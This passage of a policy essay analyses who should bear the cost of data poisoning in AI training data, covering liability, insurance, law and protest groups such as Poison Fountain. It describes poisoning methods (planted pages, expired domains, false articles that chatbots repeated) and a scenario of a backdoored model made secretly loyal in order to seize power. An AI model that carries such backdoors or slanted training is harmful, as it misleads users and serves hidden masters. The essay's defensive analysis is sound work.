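Badly designed certificates can make security worse. Anderson and Moore say that some certification schemes were so poorly run that "approved" products were less secure than random ones (quoted in TaoSecurity, *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007). The NSA's certificate of no known compromises could discourage developers from looking for poison, because a thorough search may find something they have to remove or disclose.

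Developers may also escape blame for bad answers, because customers would find it very hard to prove that poisoned training data caused them. Anderson and Moore describe a similar case in banking. American banks had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure. Staff at British banks grew careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, and the banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud than American banks did. If developers can dismiss complaints as easily, even a large security budget might not provide much protection.

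### Do large developers already have enough at stake?

The leading developers may have enough to lose that they need no encouragement. If a backdoor scandal cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue from the third quarter of 2026, the company would lose $170 million. The hypothetical team of five screening engineers would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a scandal by about half a percentage point. In Varian's terms, a company this size has a high enough ratio of benefit to cost that it should act regardless of what others do.

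Clean data may also give a developer an advantage over its rivals. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues make this argument about text written by AI, which can make later models worse if they train on too much of it. Companies that collected web data before 2022 have copies nearly free of such text, and newcomers may be unable to get anything comparable at a reasonable price. Burden and colleagues also point out that developers have their own reasons to prefer clean data, since contaminated data makes a product less attractive and could expose its developer to liability. The same reasoning applies to poison, and older copies probably also contain fewer pages planted to influence a language model.

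These are good reasons to think that large developers screen their own data, but they also make sharing less attractive. The developer in the earlier example, which saves $7 million from a $6 million screening service, would come out $1 million ahead if it kept the results secret. But if it published them and its nine rivals used them to improve their models and take $2 million of its business, it would be $1 million worse off than with no service. So it would build the service for itself, and the other nine would get nothing. If three developers were each this large, they might spend $18 million on three secret copies of work that needed doing only once.

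Secrecy also helps attackers, because a poisoned website that one developer has found and blocked can keep working against everyone else. In his analysis of attackers, Varian compares each side's ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to spend to its limit and the attacks continue. Ten developers that pooled their benefits could have a much lower ratio than any one of them, so an attack worth trying against each separately might not be worth trying against all ten together.

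Companies with a lot at stake may also not defend themselves early enough. Anderson and Moore observe that companies competing to dominate a new software market commonly neglect security at first, because customers reward new features and early release. They summarise the attitude as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and call it perfectly rational. The leading AI developers are competing in this way, although they have also paid for much of the research on poisoning.

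Developers don't publish what they spend on screening, so outsiders can't tell whether they spend too little on their own models. The case that too little is spent on shared defences is much stronger, because some new datasets were released without hashes and there is no sign that major maintainers check for poisoned data.

The parties therefore seem to underspend mainly on shared defence, and the shortfall affects people very unequally. Universities, start-ups and non-profit developers use the public datasets as they find them and can't afford a private screening team. Developers working in languages with few Wikipedia moderators face more poison and have fewer people to share the cost of finding it. Deployers that choose a small developer's free model inherit any poisoning the developer missed. Customers of the largest companies are probably safer from backdoors, but they may be no safer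 from slanted answers, which can mislead them without losing the company any sales.

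## Should the people who poison the data, or the site owners, pay?

Making people who poison shared web data pay for the harm would give them a reason to stop, just as charging a tannery for polluting a village's only well would. But most people who poison web data are harder to find than a tannery, or own less that a court could seize.

### Who the poisoners are

Some attackers want to plant something that nobody notices. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an extreme case in which someone makes an advanced AI system secretly loyal to them and later uses it to seize power. A maintainer who found one of this attacker's pages would probably learn only a false name.

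State-linked operators can be easier to identify. Researchers have described the Pravda network and its pro-Kremlin slant, for example. But a court in Paris or California has little power over people in Russia, and governments are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries.

Marketers have a product to sell, so they can usually be identified and usually have money to pay. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that companies selling peptides had spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence what chatbots say. Reddit is an attractive target because chatbots cite it often, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). The method takes very little effort. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false web article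 about being the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within a day. They must have found the article by searching, but a later crawl for training data could also pick it up.

Marketers are therefore the most promising people to charge, provided that someone can define what counts as poisoning. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on your perspective (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026).

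Protesters poison openly, and some of them explain why.

### Poison Fountain and other protest tools

Poison Fountain, which feeds faulty text and code to crawlers through other people's websites, became widely known in January 2026. Its members say on their website that they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that an anonymous insider told the news site The Register that the members work for major American AI companies.

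The project depends heavily on one person. Zhang and colleagues found that its developer wrote 54% of the posts in its Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Every participating website uses the same service, so each update reached all of them at once.

A larger Reddit group has gained 46,000 followers since January by posting absurd false news. In June its members briefly got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The claim again probably came from a search result. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because its posts are "clearly satire".

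Other tools have narrower purposes. Nightshade, from the University of Chicago, subtly alters an artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. The internet company Cloudflare offers a tarpit that traps crawlers, even to customers who pay nothing, and fills it with "realistic-looking but irrelevant pages" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *AI Data Poisoning*).

The last column shows how many Reddit posts about concrete actions against AI mentioned each tool, as counted by Zhang and colleagues.

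| Tool | Released | Purpose | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | January 2024 | Make it costly to train on unlicensed pictures | 465 |
| Nepenthes | January 2025 | Waste crawlers' time | 8 |
| Cloudflare's maze | March 2025 | Waste crawlers' time | 4 |
| Poison Fountain | December 2025 | Damage models | 64 |

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but nobody knows how many altered pictures they published. Blocking AI crawlers is more popular. By July 2025 more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to do so.

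### Why charging poisoners rarely works

Suppose a backdoor does $10 million of damage and a poisoner has a 1% chance of being caught. For the expected penalty to equal the harm, the fine would have to be

$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

Someone who spends $60 on expired domains can't pay that. Once a fine exceeds everything the poisoner owns, raising it further has no effect.

Damages are also harder to recover when many people each contribute a little. If 250 people each planted one page of the same backdoor and caused $10 million in damage, an equal share would be $40,000 each, and suing one of them could easily cost that much. Each defendant could also argue that the other 249 pages would have been enough to create the backdoor. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act, although courts can hold people who acted together jointly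 responsible. The organiser of an open campaign is therefore easier to sue than 250 strangers.

The developer would still have to prove that those pages, among billions, caused the fault. Lawyers who advise AI buyers concentrate on prevention. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a guide from the British law firm Penningtons, recommends audits and supplier contracts but doesn't discuss suing the poisoner.

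### Is it illegal to serve false content to a crawler?

As of December 2026, no reported court decision appears to address this question. Most published analysis concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. One clause forbids knowingly transmitting information or code and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program.

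*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concludes that poisoning very likely violates this clause. But it considers a company's system that learns from what users send in, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which internet trolls taught within 24 hours to make racist remarks. A poisoned web page is different because the crawler requests it. A court would have to decide whether answering that request counts as transmitting something harmful without authorisation.

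In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues found the law unclear even when people submit the poisoned data themselves. They imagine a lender that asks the public to rate behaviour as risky or cautious. Teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders labelled as cautious, and one teenager, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. A prosecutor could compare this to planting malicious software. The teenagers could reply that they used the system as the lender invited them to, and cite the case of a gambler who found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine pay out. A court declined to treat him as a hacker because he had bypassed no security.

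Poison Fountain's operator may face more legal risk than most people who poison data, because the project's website states an intention to cause damage. The CFAA also covers attempts, so a prosecutor might not need to show that the poison worked. An artist who alters their own pictures to discourage copying has a much better defence.

Fraud law fits data poisoning poorly. To prove wire fraud, the main federal offence, a prosecutor must show a material deception over a communications network, an intent to defraud, and a scheme that would cost the victim money or property. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) adds that in a civil case the victim must usually have relied on the false statement. A developer that never read the page would struggle to show this. It is also unsettled whether anyone can defraud a machine. Prosecutors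 argued that something similar was possible in their case against Aaron Swartz, an activist who had disguised his computer's identity while downloading academic articles in bulk, but the case ended without a verdict. A fraud case would be easier to bring against a marketer whose planted claims persuade people to buy a worthless product, because the buyers are people who have lost money.

A federal law against false web pages would face First Amendment objections. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, holding that speech doesn't lose protection just because it is false. A broad new offence could also deter the researchers who find these weaknesses. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that the Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy doesn't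 prevent companies from suing researchers.

### The protesters' case

The protesters have a serious argument that begins with consent. Developers trained image generators on the work of huge numbers of artists without paying them, and some of those artists now compete with the generated images. Artists can ask crawlers to stay away, but *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, points out that compliance is voluntary and that smaller AI companies have no incentive to comply. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) defends poisoning as a response to the unequal ownership and the exploitation of data. It advises, "If everyone wants your data, oblige them", but rejects vigilantism.

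Crawlers also cost site owners money. Tori Noble, who defends open crawling in an article for Techdirt, accepts that AI bots can slow websites or knock them offline, and that some sites can't afford to upgrade. CircleID's *The hiQ Decision Legalized Infrastructure Theft*, an opinion piece, calls the companies behind the bots free riders because site owners pay for the bandwidth and often get nothing back. If that is right, site owners already subsidise these companies and have little reason to pay for their security too.

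The courts offer site owners limited help. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's guide *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026), scraping is not inherently illegal in the United States, but it can lead to claims over copyright, contracts or computer misuse. An owner might also sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property. In California, the claimant must now show damage to the server itself, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) says trespass and computer-misuse claims typically work only against whoever did the scraping. If a developer trains on Common Crawl's copy of the gardener's article, the gardener could usually sue the developer only over copyright.

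The protesters can therefore argue that developers who claim the right to copy whatever is public should accept it as they find it. A company that takes pages without asking has no agreement with their owner, so nobody has promised it that the pages are accurate. People publish jokes, fiction and mistakes on their own websites all the time.

### The harm to people who took nothing

This argument works best against a crawler that ignored a clear refusal. Common Crawl apparently received no refusal from the site hosting the Nepenthes maze. Zhang and colleagues checked the site's robots.txt file and found that it barred crawlers only from the download folders, not from the maze. Poison Fountain's service returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt, so a crawler that checks for permission finds no refusal. A site owner's right to turn crawlers away doesn't obviously include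 a right to let them in and give them something harmful to pass on.

Once poison is in a shared archive, it also reaches university laboratories and others who can't afford to filter it out. Noble's examples of people who depend on crawling include journalists investigating discrimination and archivists preserving old websites. If a model did learn Poison Fountain's faulty code, programmers who used the model and the customers who used their software would suffer first. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage".

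Poisoning differs from a strike, which protesters could cite as a form of protest that many people think is justified even though it hurts bystanders. Strikers withdraw their work, and the public can see that they have done so. A website can do the equivalent by blocking crawlers, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a poisoned model may not know that a protest is going on. Researchers who test poisoning have been more careful. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) studied how poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do scientific research, and kept its data behind a password and off the public internet. The paper describes this as the only ethical way to run a realistic test.

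The protesters have a good case for refusing crawlers and a reasonable one for wasting the time of crawlers that ignore the refusal. They have a much weaker case for putting harmful material into an archive that others share, and the consent argument does not support people who plant comments on someone else's website.

### Should site owners secure their sites?

The gardener didn't write the planted comment, but could have stopped it. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects site owners from liability for what visitors post, so a duty to keep comments clean for AI training would be a big change.

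Making site owners moderate comments would also be expensive. There seems to be no published estimate of the cost for small sites, but if moderation takes ten minutes a week at $20 an hour, each site would spend about $173 a year, or $173 million for a million sites. The hypothetical team of five screening engineers at Common Crawl would cost about 1/200 as much, though it couldn't catch everything, and moderation also benefits a site's readers. Many owners would probably just remove their comment boxes. Safer default settings in WordPress would be much less of a burden on them.

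Large platforms can reasonably do more. Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements to its detection software block 23 million views of spam a day and have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. Reddit makes money from its users' conversations, so it has its own reasons to keep them genuine. But relying on platforms has limits. Reddit tolerated the rabies posts, and a joke that is harmless to its readers may still mislead an AI system.

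Expired domains are a harder case. If renewal costs $12 a year, keeping a dead website's address for another decade would cost only $120, but the owner may have closed the business or died, gets nothing for the money, and can't know which datasets still list the site's pictures. A duty to renew would also have no clear end, because people keep using old datasets. It makes more sense to ask the dataset's maintainer to act, since the maintainer has the list of addresses and can check automatically which domains have lapsed.

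Calo and colleagues would place more of the duty on the companies that build AI systems. They argue that failing to anticipate this kind of trickery is as irresponsible as having inadequate security.

### Would paying or asking remove the motive?

Poisoning might benefit some artists by encouraging companies to license their work. Shawn Shan, one of Nightshade's creators, said in *Meet Nightshade* (Keegan, 2023) that the tool could give companies and artists an incentive "to work together". Ben Zhao, who co-leads the project, told Scientific American that companies may prefer to buy licences if cleaning scraped pictures becomes slow and expensive enough.

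Whether developers pay artists for licenses depends on the prices. Suppose a developer wants a million pictures that would cost $2 million to license. If it could clean unlicensed copies for $500,000 and expected the remaining poison to do $300,000 of damage, it would save $1.2 million by not paying the artists (ignoring any copyright claims). Nightshade would have to raise the developer's total from $800,000 to more than $2 million to change that decision. This may be difficult. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training or simply enlarge the pictures. The defense also burdens artists, since processing one picture can take hours.

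Developers should also be careful about paying people to stop poisoning data, because this would encourage others to start. They could instead pay a licence or crawling fee to everyone whose work they use, including those who never poisoned anything.

Asking permission and respecting the answer would cost less in fees but mean losing more data. It would also remove the protesters' best argument, at least for new crawls. Nobody appears to have tested whether either approach reduces poisoning.

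Neither would satisfy Poison Fountain, whose members object to the technology itself. A project insider told The Register that it was too late to stop AI's advance and that "What's left is weapons." A state-linked operator wants political influence, and a marketer already earns money from planted claims. A covert attacker could accept a licence fee and keep planting pages.

If fewer people poisoned data in protest, maintainers would have less junk to remove, but this would do little to prevent a deliberate backdoor. Even if nine out of ten protesters stopped, a covert attacker would need no more poisoned documents than before, and developers would still need a way to catch the attacker.

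## Would liability make the best-placed party pay?

A court that can't reach the person who poisoned the data could still order someone who handled it to pay for the harm. Economists judge such orders mainly by what people do in advance to avoid them. A developer that expects to pay for its customers' losses has a reason to prevent those losses, even if it doesn't care about its customers.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the best-known answer to who should pay. As Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain it, when any one of several parties could prevent an accident, the law should hold liable whoever could do so at the lowest cost. Calabresi called this party the least-cost avoider, and it might be the injurer, the victim or a third party. If bargaining cost nothing, it would hardly matter whom the law held liable, because the others would pay the least-cost avoider to act. But bargaining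 among thousands of users of a dataset costs a great deal, so it helps if the law makes the least-cost avoider liable from the start.

### A maintainer with a cheap defence and no money

Suppose poison in a dataset has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, which is an expected loss of $10 million. The dataset's maintainer could prevent $8 million of that expected loss by spending $500,000 on screening. A developer that trains on the dataset could prevent $7 million of it by spending $2 million.

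| Who acts | Cost of defence | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer only | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Maintainer only | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |

The maintainer is the least-cost avoider. Once it has acted, only $2 million of expected loss remains, so the developer's own $2 million of screening could at best break even.

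Suppose the victims can sue the maintainer, which owns $300,000. Without screening, it has a 10% chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $30,000. Screening would lower the chance to 2% and the expected cost to $6,000. The maintainer would have to spend $500,000 on screening, more than it owns, to reduce its expected cost by $24,000, so it won't screen. After an attack, the victims would share $300,000.

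Lawyers call a party in this position judgment proof. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that firms as well as individuals can cause more harm than their assets and insurance would cover. In this example, the threat of a lawsuit would change the maintainer's behaviour only if the maintainer owned more than $6.25 million, over four times Common Crawl's reserves in 2024.

If the law holds the developer liable instead, doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 million. Screening the data itself would cut that to $5 million, and paying the maintainer $500,000 to screen it would cut it to $2.5 million, including the payment. The developer would therefore pay the maintainer, and would do so at any price below $3 million. Without liability, it would pay the $500,000 only if it bore at least $625,000 of the $10 million expected loss itself.

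In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) recommended that when it is unclear who the least-cost avoider is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily induce the right party to act. Developers fit that description well because they know which datasets they use, have few maintainers to approach, and have the money to make a deal with them. Chatbot users are too numerous to organise one.

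A related argument supports holding a large contractor liable for accidents that a small subcontractor causes. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that such liability works when the richer party has some control over the poorer one. A developer that downloads Common Crawl's free archive has much less control over Common Crawl than a contractor has over a firm it hires, so the developer would first have to offer money in return for a say in how the data is screened.

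The example also has only one developer. If twenty developers shared the expected loss equally, none would save enough from the screening to justify paying for it alone, so they would still have to agree on how to split the cost.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have.

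The usual way of defining enough care comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour for the US government, broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. The man in charge of the barge had been away for 21 hours. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and could not recover all its losses. Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

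B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss.

In the earlier example of how much one firm should spend, a backdoor would cost the developer an expected $200,000 a year and its customers an expected $600,000, and each further $50,000 of screening does less good than the last. Schäfer and Schönenberger read Hand's test as applying to each additional precaution, so a court would assess each $50,000 separately.

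| Annual spending on screening | Expected loss for everyone | Saved by the last $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $800,000 | |
| $50,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | $267,000 | $133,000 |
| $150,000 | $200,000 | $67,000 |
| $200,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |

Omitting the third step would be negligent, because it costs $50,000 and would prevent $67,000 in expected losses, but omitting the fourth would not be. Hand's test would therefore lead the developer to spend $150,000, the best amount for everyone together, instead of the $50,000 it would choose alone.

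Under strict liability, the developer would also spend $150,000, but would then have to pay for any harm that still occurred. Under negligence, a developer that had spent enough would owe its customers nothing, so they would bear their $150,000 share of the remaining expected loss.

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much risky activity takes place, a point Shavell (1980) developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Schäfer and Schönenberger give an example of an activity worth 100 to the person doing it, with precautions that cost 80 and remaining harm to others of 30. Under negligence, the person takes the precautions, owes nothing for the remaining harm and gains 20, although society as a whole loses 10. Under strict liability, the person would have to pay for that harm and so stays out. A developer deciding whether to add another billion web pages faces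 the same choice. If careful screening is enough to avoid liability, the developer has no reason to ask whether the extra pages are worth the remaining risk.

Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they have to measure the harm but don't have to work out what good screening costs or how well it works. But a victim that expects full compensation has little reason to be careful. If the developer had to cover every fraudulent refund, the garden-centre chain could save money by letting its chatbot issue refunds without staff approval. Courts can deal with this by denying compensation to a victim that took too little care.

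Calabresi's rule is simplest when one party's precaution is enough. Shavell notes that the idea of a least-cost avoider relies on this assumption. It often fails for poisoning, because screening the data and limiting what the finished chatbot can do protect against different failures. Suppose a developer and a large deployer could each spend $3 million to cut a $10 million expected loss by $4 million. Both should do so. If a strict rule split the damages equally, each would save only $2 million by spending $3 million, so neither would act. Under a negligence rule, both would spend the $3 million, because a careless party would expect to pay $6 million if the other had been careful and $5 million if neither had.

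Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, object to placing the whole burden on one party. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use them, and users may not know those weaknesses. They argue that a single responsible party would have to answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew and could have prevented. Dividing it this way is fairer, and the two-party example suggests it can also be more effective. But it lets each defendant blame the others, and a victim may have to sue several companies to recover anything.

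### What happened with cash machines

American banks had to refund most disputed cash-machine withdrawals and British banks usually didn't, so comparing the two countries is a way to test the effect of liability.

Anderson reports in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that dishonest claims under the rule cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, and that the rule encouraged banks to invest in encryption and video cameras. British banks kept no central record of complaints, so they couldn't see patterns of fraud.

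British banks may not have known how often their own cash machine systems failed. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day, or one in 1.5 million. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, that figure changed to one in 250,000, then 100,000, then 34,000. Anderson guessed one in 10,000. At that rate, about a quarter of people who used a machine every week for fifty years would have at least one problem.

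Anderson was advising the customers in that lawsuit, and the paper doesn't compare total fraud losses in the two countries. The paper also shows that liability had limited effects in America. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of them had installed security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that the card networks expected them to use.

The most useful lesson for web data is that the burden of proof can encourage record-keeping. A bank that had to disprove a claim had a reason to keep evidence that customers could not have gathered themselves. Developers are in a similar position because they hold the training data and outsiders don't. If developers had to show where a disputed answer came from, they would probably keep much better records of their sources.

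The refund rule itself would be harder to copy. A customer can see a missing $200 on a bank statement, with a date and a location, but chatbot users have no similar record of the slanted answers they received. Models also make many mistakes unrelated to poisoning, so a developer that had to disprove every claim could face far more weak claims than the banks did.

### Chip cards, and the fraud that moved online

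In October 2015, the American card networks changed who paid when a criminal copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop. Until then, the bank that issued the card had usually covered the loss. Under the new rule, the loss went to whichever side had not adopted chips, which are much harder to copy. A shop that still swiped cards had to pay if the customer's bank had issued a chip card.

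Visa reported that losses from counterfeit cards at merchants with chip readers fell 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. The Federal Reserve's payments study shows less favorable results for card fraud as a whole.

| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, mostly online and by phone | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
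| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

Remote fraud grew by $1.17 billion, more than the $770 million fall in fraud committed in person. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because people were buying more online. But a chip doesn't protect a card number typed into a website, so criminals had a reason to switch to remote fraud.

Chip cards, like hashes, needed two parties to act. The bank had to issue the chip and the shop had to read it, and the new rule penalised whichever one hadn't done its part when the other had. A similar rule for images could make a developer pay for harm from swapped pictures if the maintainer had published hashes and the developer hadn't checked them. The maintainer would need no money for this to work.

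A liability rule for poisoned data would probably achieve less than the one for card fraud, for two reasons. First, a strict hash check can discard most of a dataset's available images, whereas chip readers cost shops money but didn't make them turn away most of their honest customers. Second, attackers could change methods, as card fraudsters did. If developers checked every hash, attackers might switch to poisoning comments, which hashes don't catch. An evaluation of such a rule should therefore consider total harm, not only harm through the route it closed.

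The card networks could also impose the rule by contract on every bank and shop that wanted to take their cards, and their systems recorded whether each payment had used the chip. Nobody has that power over web data. Common Crawl's archive is open to anyone, and Common Crawl cannot see what users do with their copies.

### Tracing a bad answer to a bad page

A customer who sues over a poisoned model has to show that the model's answer caused a loss and that planted text in the training data caused the answer. The answer might instead have come from a web search, an honest mistake on a website or a hallucination.

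Tools can help with part of this. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's own models for passages that match an answer word for word. It depends on access to that data, which the institute publishes and the leading commercial developers don't. A match also doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, and an answer that reflects a planted preference for Citroën may not match any passage. The cleanest test would be to train a second model without the suspect pages and compare the two, but for a large commercial model this could cost more than most claims are worth.

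Courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Shavell explains how this can remove the incentive to be careful. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers that cost users $10,000 each, and poison caused ten of them. If nobody can tell which ten, there is only a 10% chance that poison caused any given claimant's loss. All 100 claims fail, and the developer pays nothing for the $100,000 of harm that poison caused.

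Under proportional liability, the developer would pay each claimant 10% of the loss, or $1,000, for a total of $100,000, which matches the harm the poison did. Courts have sometimes used this approach when several firms sold the same harmful product, dividing the damages by market share. But it requires knowing the 10% figure, and nobody has measured what share of any commercial model's errors comes from poison.

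Delay further weakens the threat of liability. Poisoned data can take months to reach users, and a backdoor may then go untriggered for years. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats a $10 million judgment five years away as $6.2 million today, and a start-up may reasonably expect not to exist by then.

Many victims will never sue. If a poisoned recommendation costs a million people $2 each, the total is $2 million, but no one will hire a lawyer over $2. In Shavell's example, an injurer could spend 1 to turn a certain loss of 100 into a 1% chance of that loss. If suing costs the victim 200, the victim won't sue, so the injurer won't take the precaution and society loses 100. A believable threat to sue would have cut the total cost to 4. Group claims help with small losses, but they need the same proof of cause. They are also expensive, since by several estimates that Shavell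 cites, the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Courts could make up for claims that are never brought by raising the damages in cases that succeed, and large developers could afford the higher damages far more often than the people who plant poison. But if courts sometimes mistook ordinary errors for poison, they would raise the damages in those cases too.

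These problems vary with the kind of attack. Liability could work reasonably well when a hijacked agent deletes a company's files, because there is a log, a date and a repair bill. It would probably help least with slanted answers about a government, the harm that researchers have documented best, because the reader has no financial loss to claim.

### What counts as careful when no defence is proven?

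A negligence rule needs a standard of care, and there are few candidates for web data. If a judge required hashes, developers would have to discard a lot of good images. FineWeb's filters would be a poor standard too, because they discard most genuine technical documentation and attackers can easily get past them.

If the standard of care is too low, Shavell shows, companies will meet it and do no more. If it is somewhat too high, they will overspend to meet it, but if it is far too high, they will ignore it, choose the level of care that suits them and accept that they may have to pay damages. When companies can't predict what a court will require, they tend to take too much care, which could mean throwing away useful text from small websites and in less common languages.

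Attackers can also read a fixed list of precautions and find ways around it. A developer that had taken every listed precaution would owe nothing when the next attack succeeded, and would have no financial reason to look for a better method.

These are good arguments for strict liability, which leaves the choice of method to the developer. But the economist Franzoni finds that, under scientific uncertainty, negligence is particularly suitable for systematic harms with many victims, such as those from design defects. A poisoned model used by millions fits that description. There is no agreed estimate of how likely poisoning is, so strict liability would leave a developer with a large risk it couldn't measure.

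A court could reduce the problem by judging how a developer worked instead of which filter it used. It could ask whether the developer kept records of its sources, tested suspicious ones and acted on warnings. This standard wouldn't become obsolete with each new attack, though a developer could meet it and still fail to detect poisoned data.

### Could insurers set the standard?

An insurer could work out what good practice is if it can see what its customers do. In the earlier example, a developer strictly liable for a 10% chance of $100 million in harm would pay a premium of about $10 million, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer could confirm that the maintainer had screened the data, the premium would fall to $2 million, and the developer would spend $500,000 on screening to save $8 million. If the insurer couldn't check, it would charge the same premium with or without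 screening. The developer would have no reason to pay for screening, so full insurance would make the data less safe.

Maintainers would not buy this insurance. Shavell observes that when someone with $10,000 insures against a $100,000 claim, most of the premium covers losses they could not have paid themselves. The maintainer with $300,000 would be charged the same $10 million premium to protect itself from an expected loss of $30,000. If the law required it to buy insurance, it would have to close.

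Insurers have moved in both directions on AI:

- AXA XL, which insures businesses, announced an addition to its cyber policies in October 2024 for companies that build their own generative AI. It names data poisoning among the risks it covers.
- Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies.
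- W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms.
- Armilla sells policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in earlier tests.

Armilla's approach avoids some of the tracing problem because it depends on a drop in performance, regardless of which document caused it. It works poorly for backdoors, though, because they don't lower performance on ordinary questions.

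A company's general insurance policy may not cover poisoning, and a specialised policy may cover only the company's own costs, not customers' claims. These gaps matter for how strict the law can be. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls strict liability for those who deploy AI agents an open legal question, and warns that it could stop companies using agents at all if they cannot manage and insure the exposure.

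Insurers have influenced security before. After a wave of ransomware claims around 2020, many refused to cover companies that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. They had thousands of ransomware claims to learn from but appear to have none for poisoning of shared web data, so they would have to set premiums largely by guesswork. One poisoned dataset could also harm many customers at once, whereas an insurer normally relies on most of its customers not making a claim in a given year.

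That shared exposure does give a large insurer an unusual reason to help. Suppose it covered seven of the ten developers in the earlier example, where a $6 million screening service would save each developer $1 million. The insurer would avoid $7 million in claims, so it would gain by paying for the service itself, even though rivals insuring the other three developers would benefit for free. No insurer appears to have tried this.

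### Would liability close the open datasets?

The strongest practical objection to liability is that it would destroy the shared data it was supposed to protect. A $10 million judgment would be almost seven times Common Crawl's 2024 reserves. Its directors might sensibly shut the archive or restrict it to customers who signed away their right to sue. LAION's volunteers would have even less reason to continue. Large developers already have their own crawlers and private copies of the web, so they would carry on with fewer competitors.

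Lawmakers could address most of this by exempting maintainers and crawl providers that give their data away, while keeping commercial users liable. The exemption would give up very little protection. In the example, screening would cost the maintainer $500,000 and save it only $24,000 in expected liability, so it would not screen with or without the threat of a lawsuit. The developer would still want the screening and have the money to pay for it. The exemption need not cover a maintainer that finds poisoned data and hides it.

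Companies might try to exploit the exemption by paying a non-profit to collect their data. They would gain little, because liability would attach to the commercial use of the data, not its collection.

Small commercial developers are harder to protect. A $2 million screening programme is a minor expense for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business. Lawmakers could cap a small company's liability, but a cap would weaken its incentive to screen, as a lack of money does for the maintainer. With a cap of $1 million, a company facing a 10% chance of a claim would expect to lose $100,000, so screening that removed 80% of the risk would be worth only $80,000 to it. Shavell describes the opposite policy, keeping companies below a certain size out of a risky activity, and warns that this would exclude some whose work does more good than harm.

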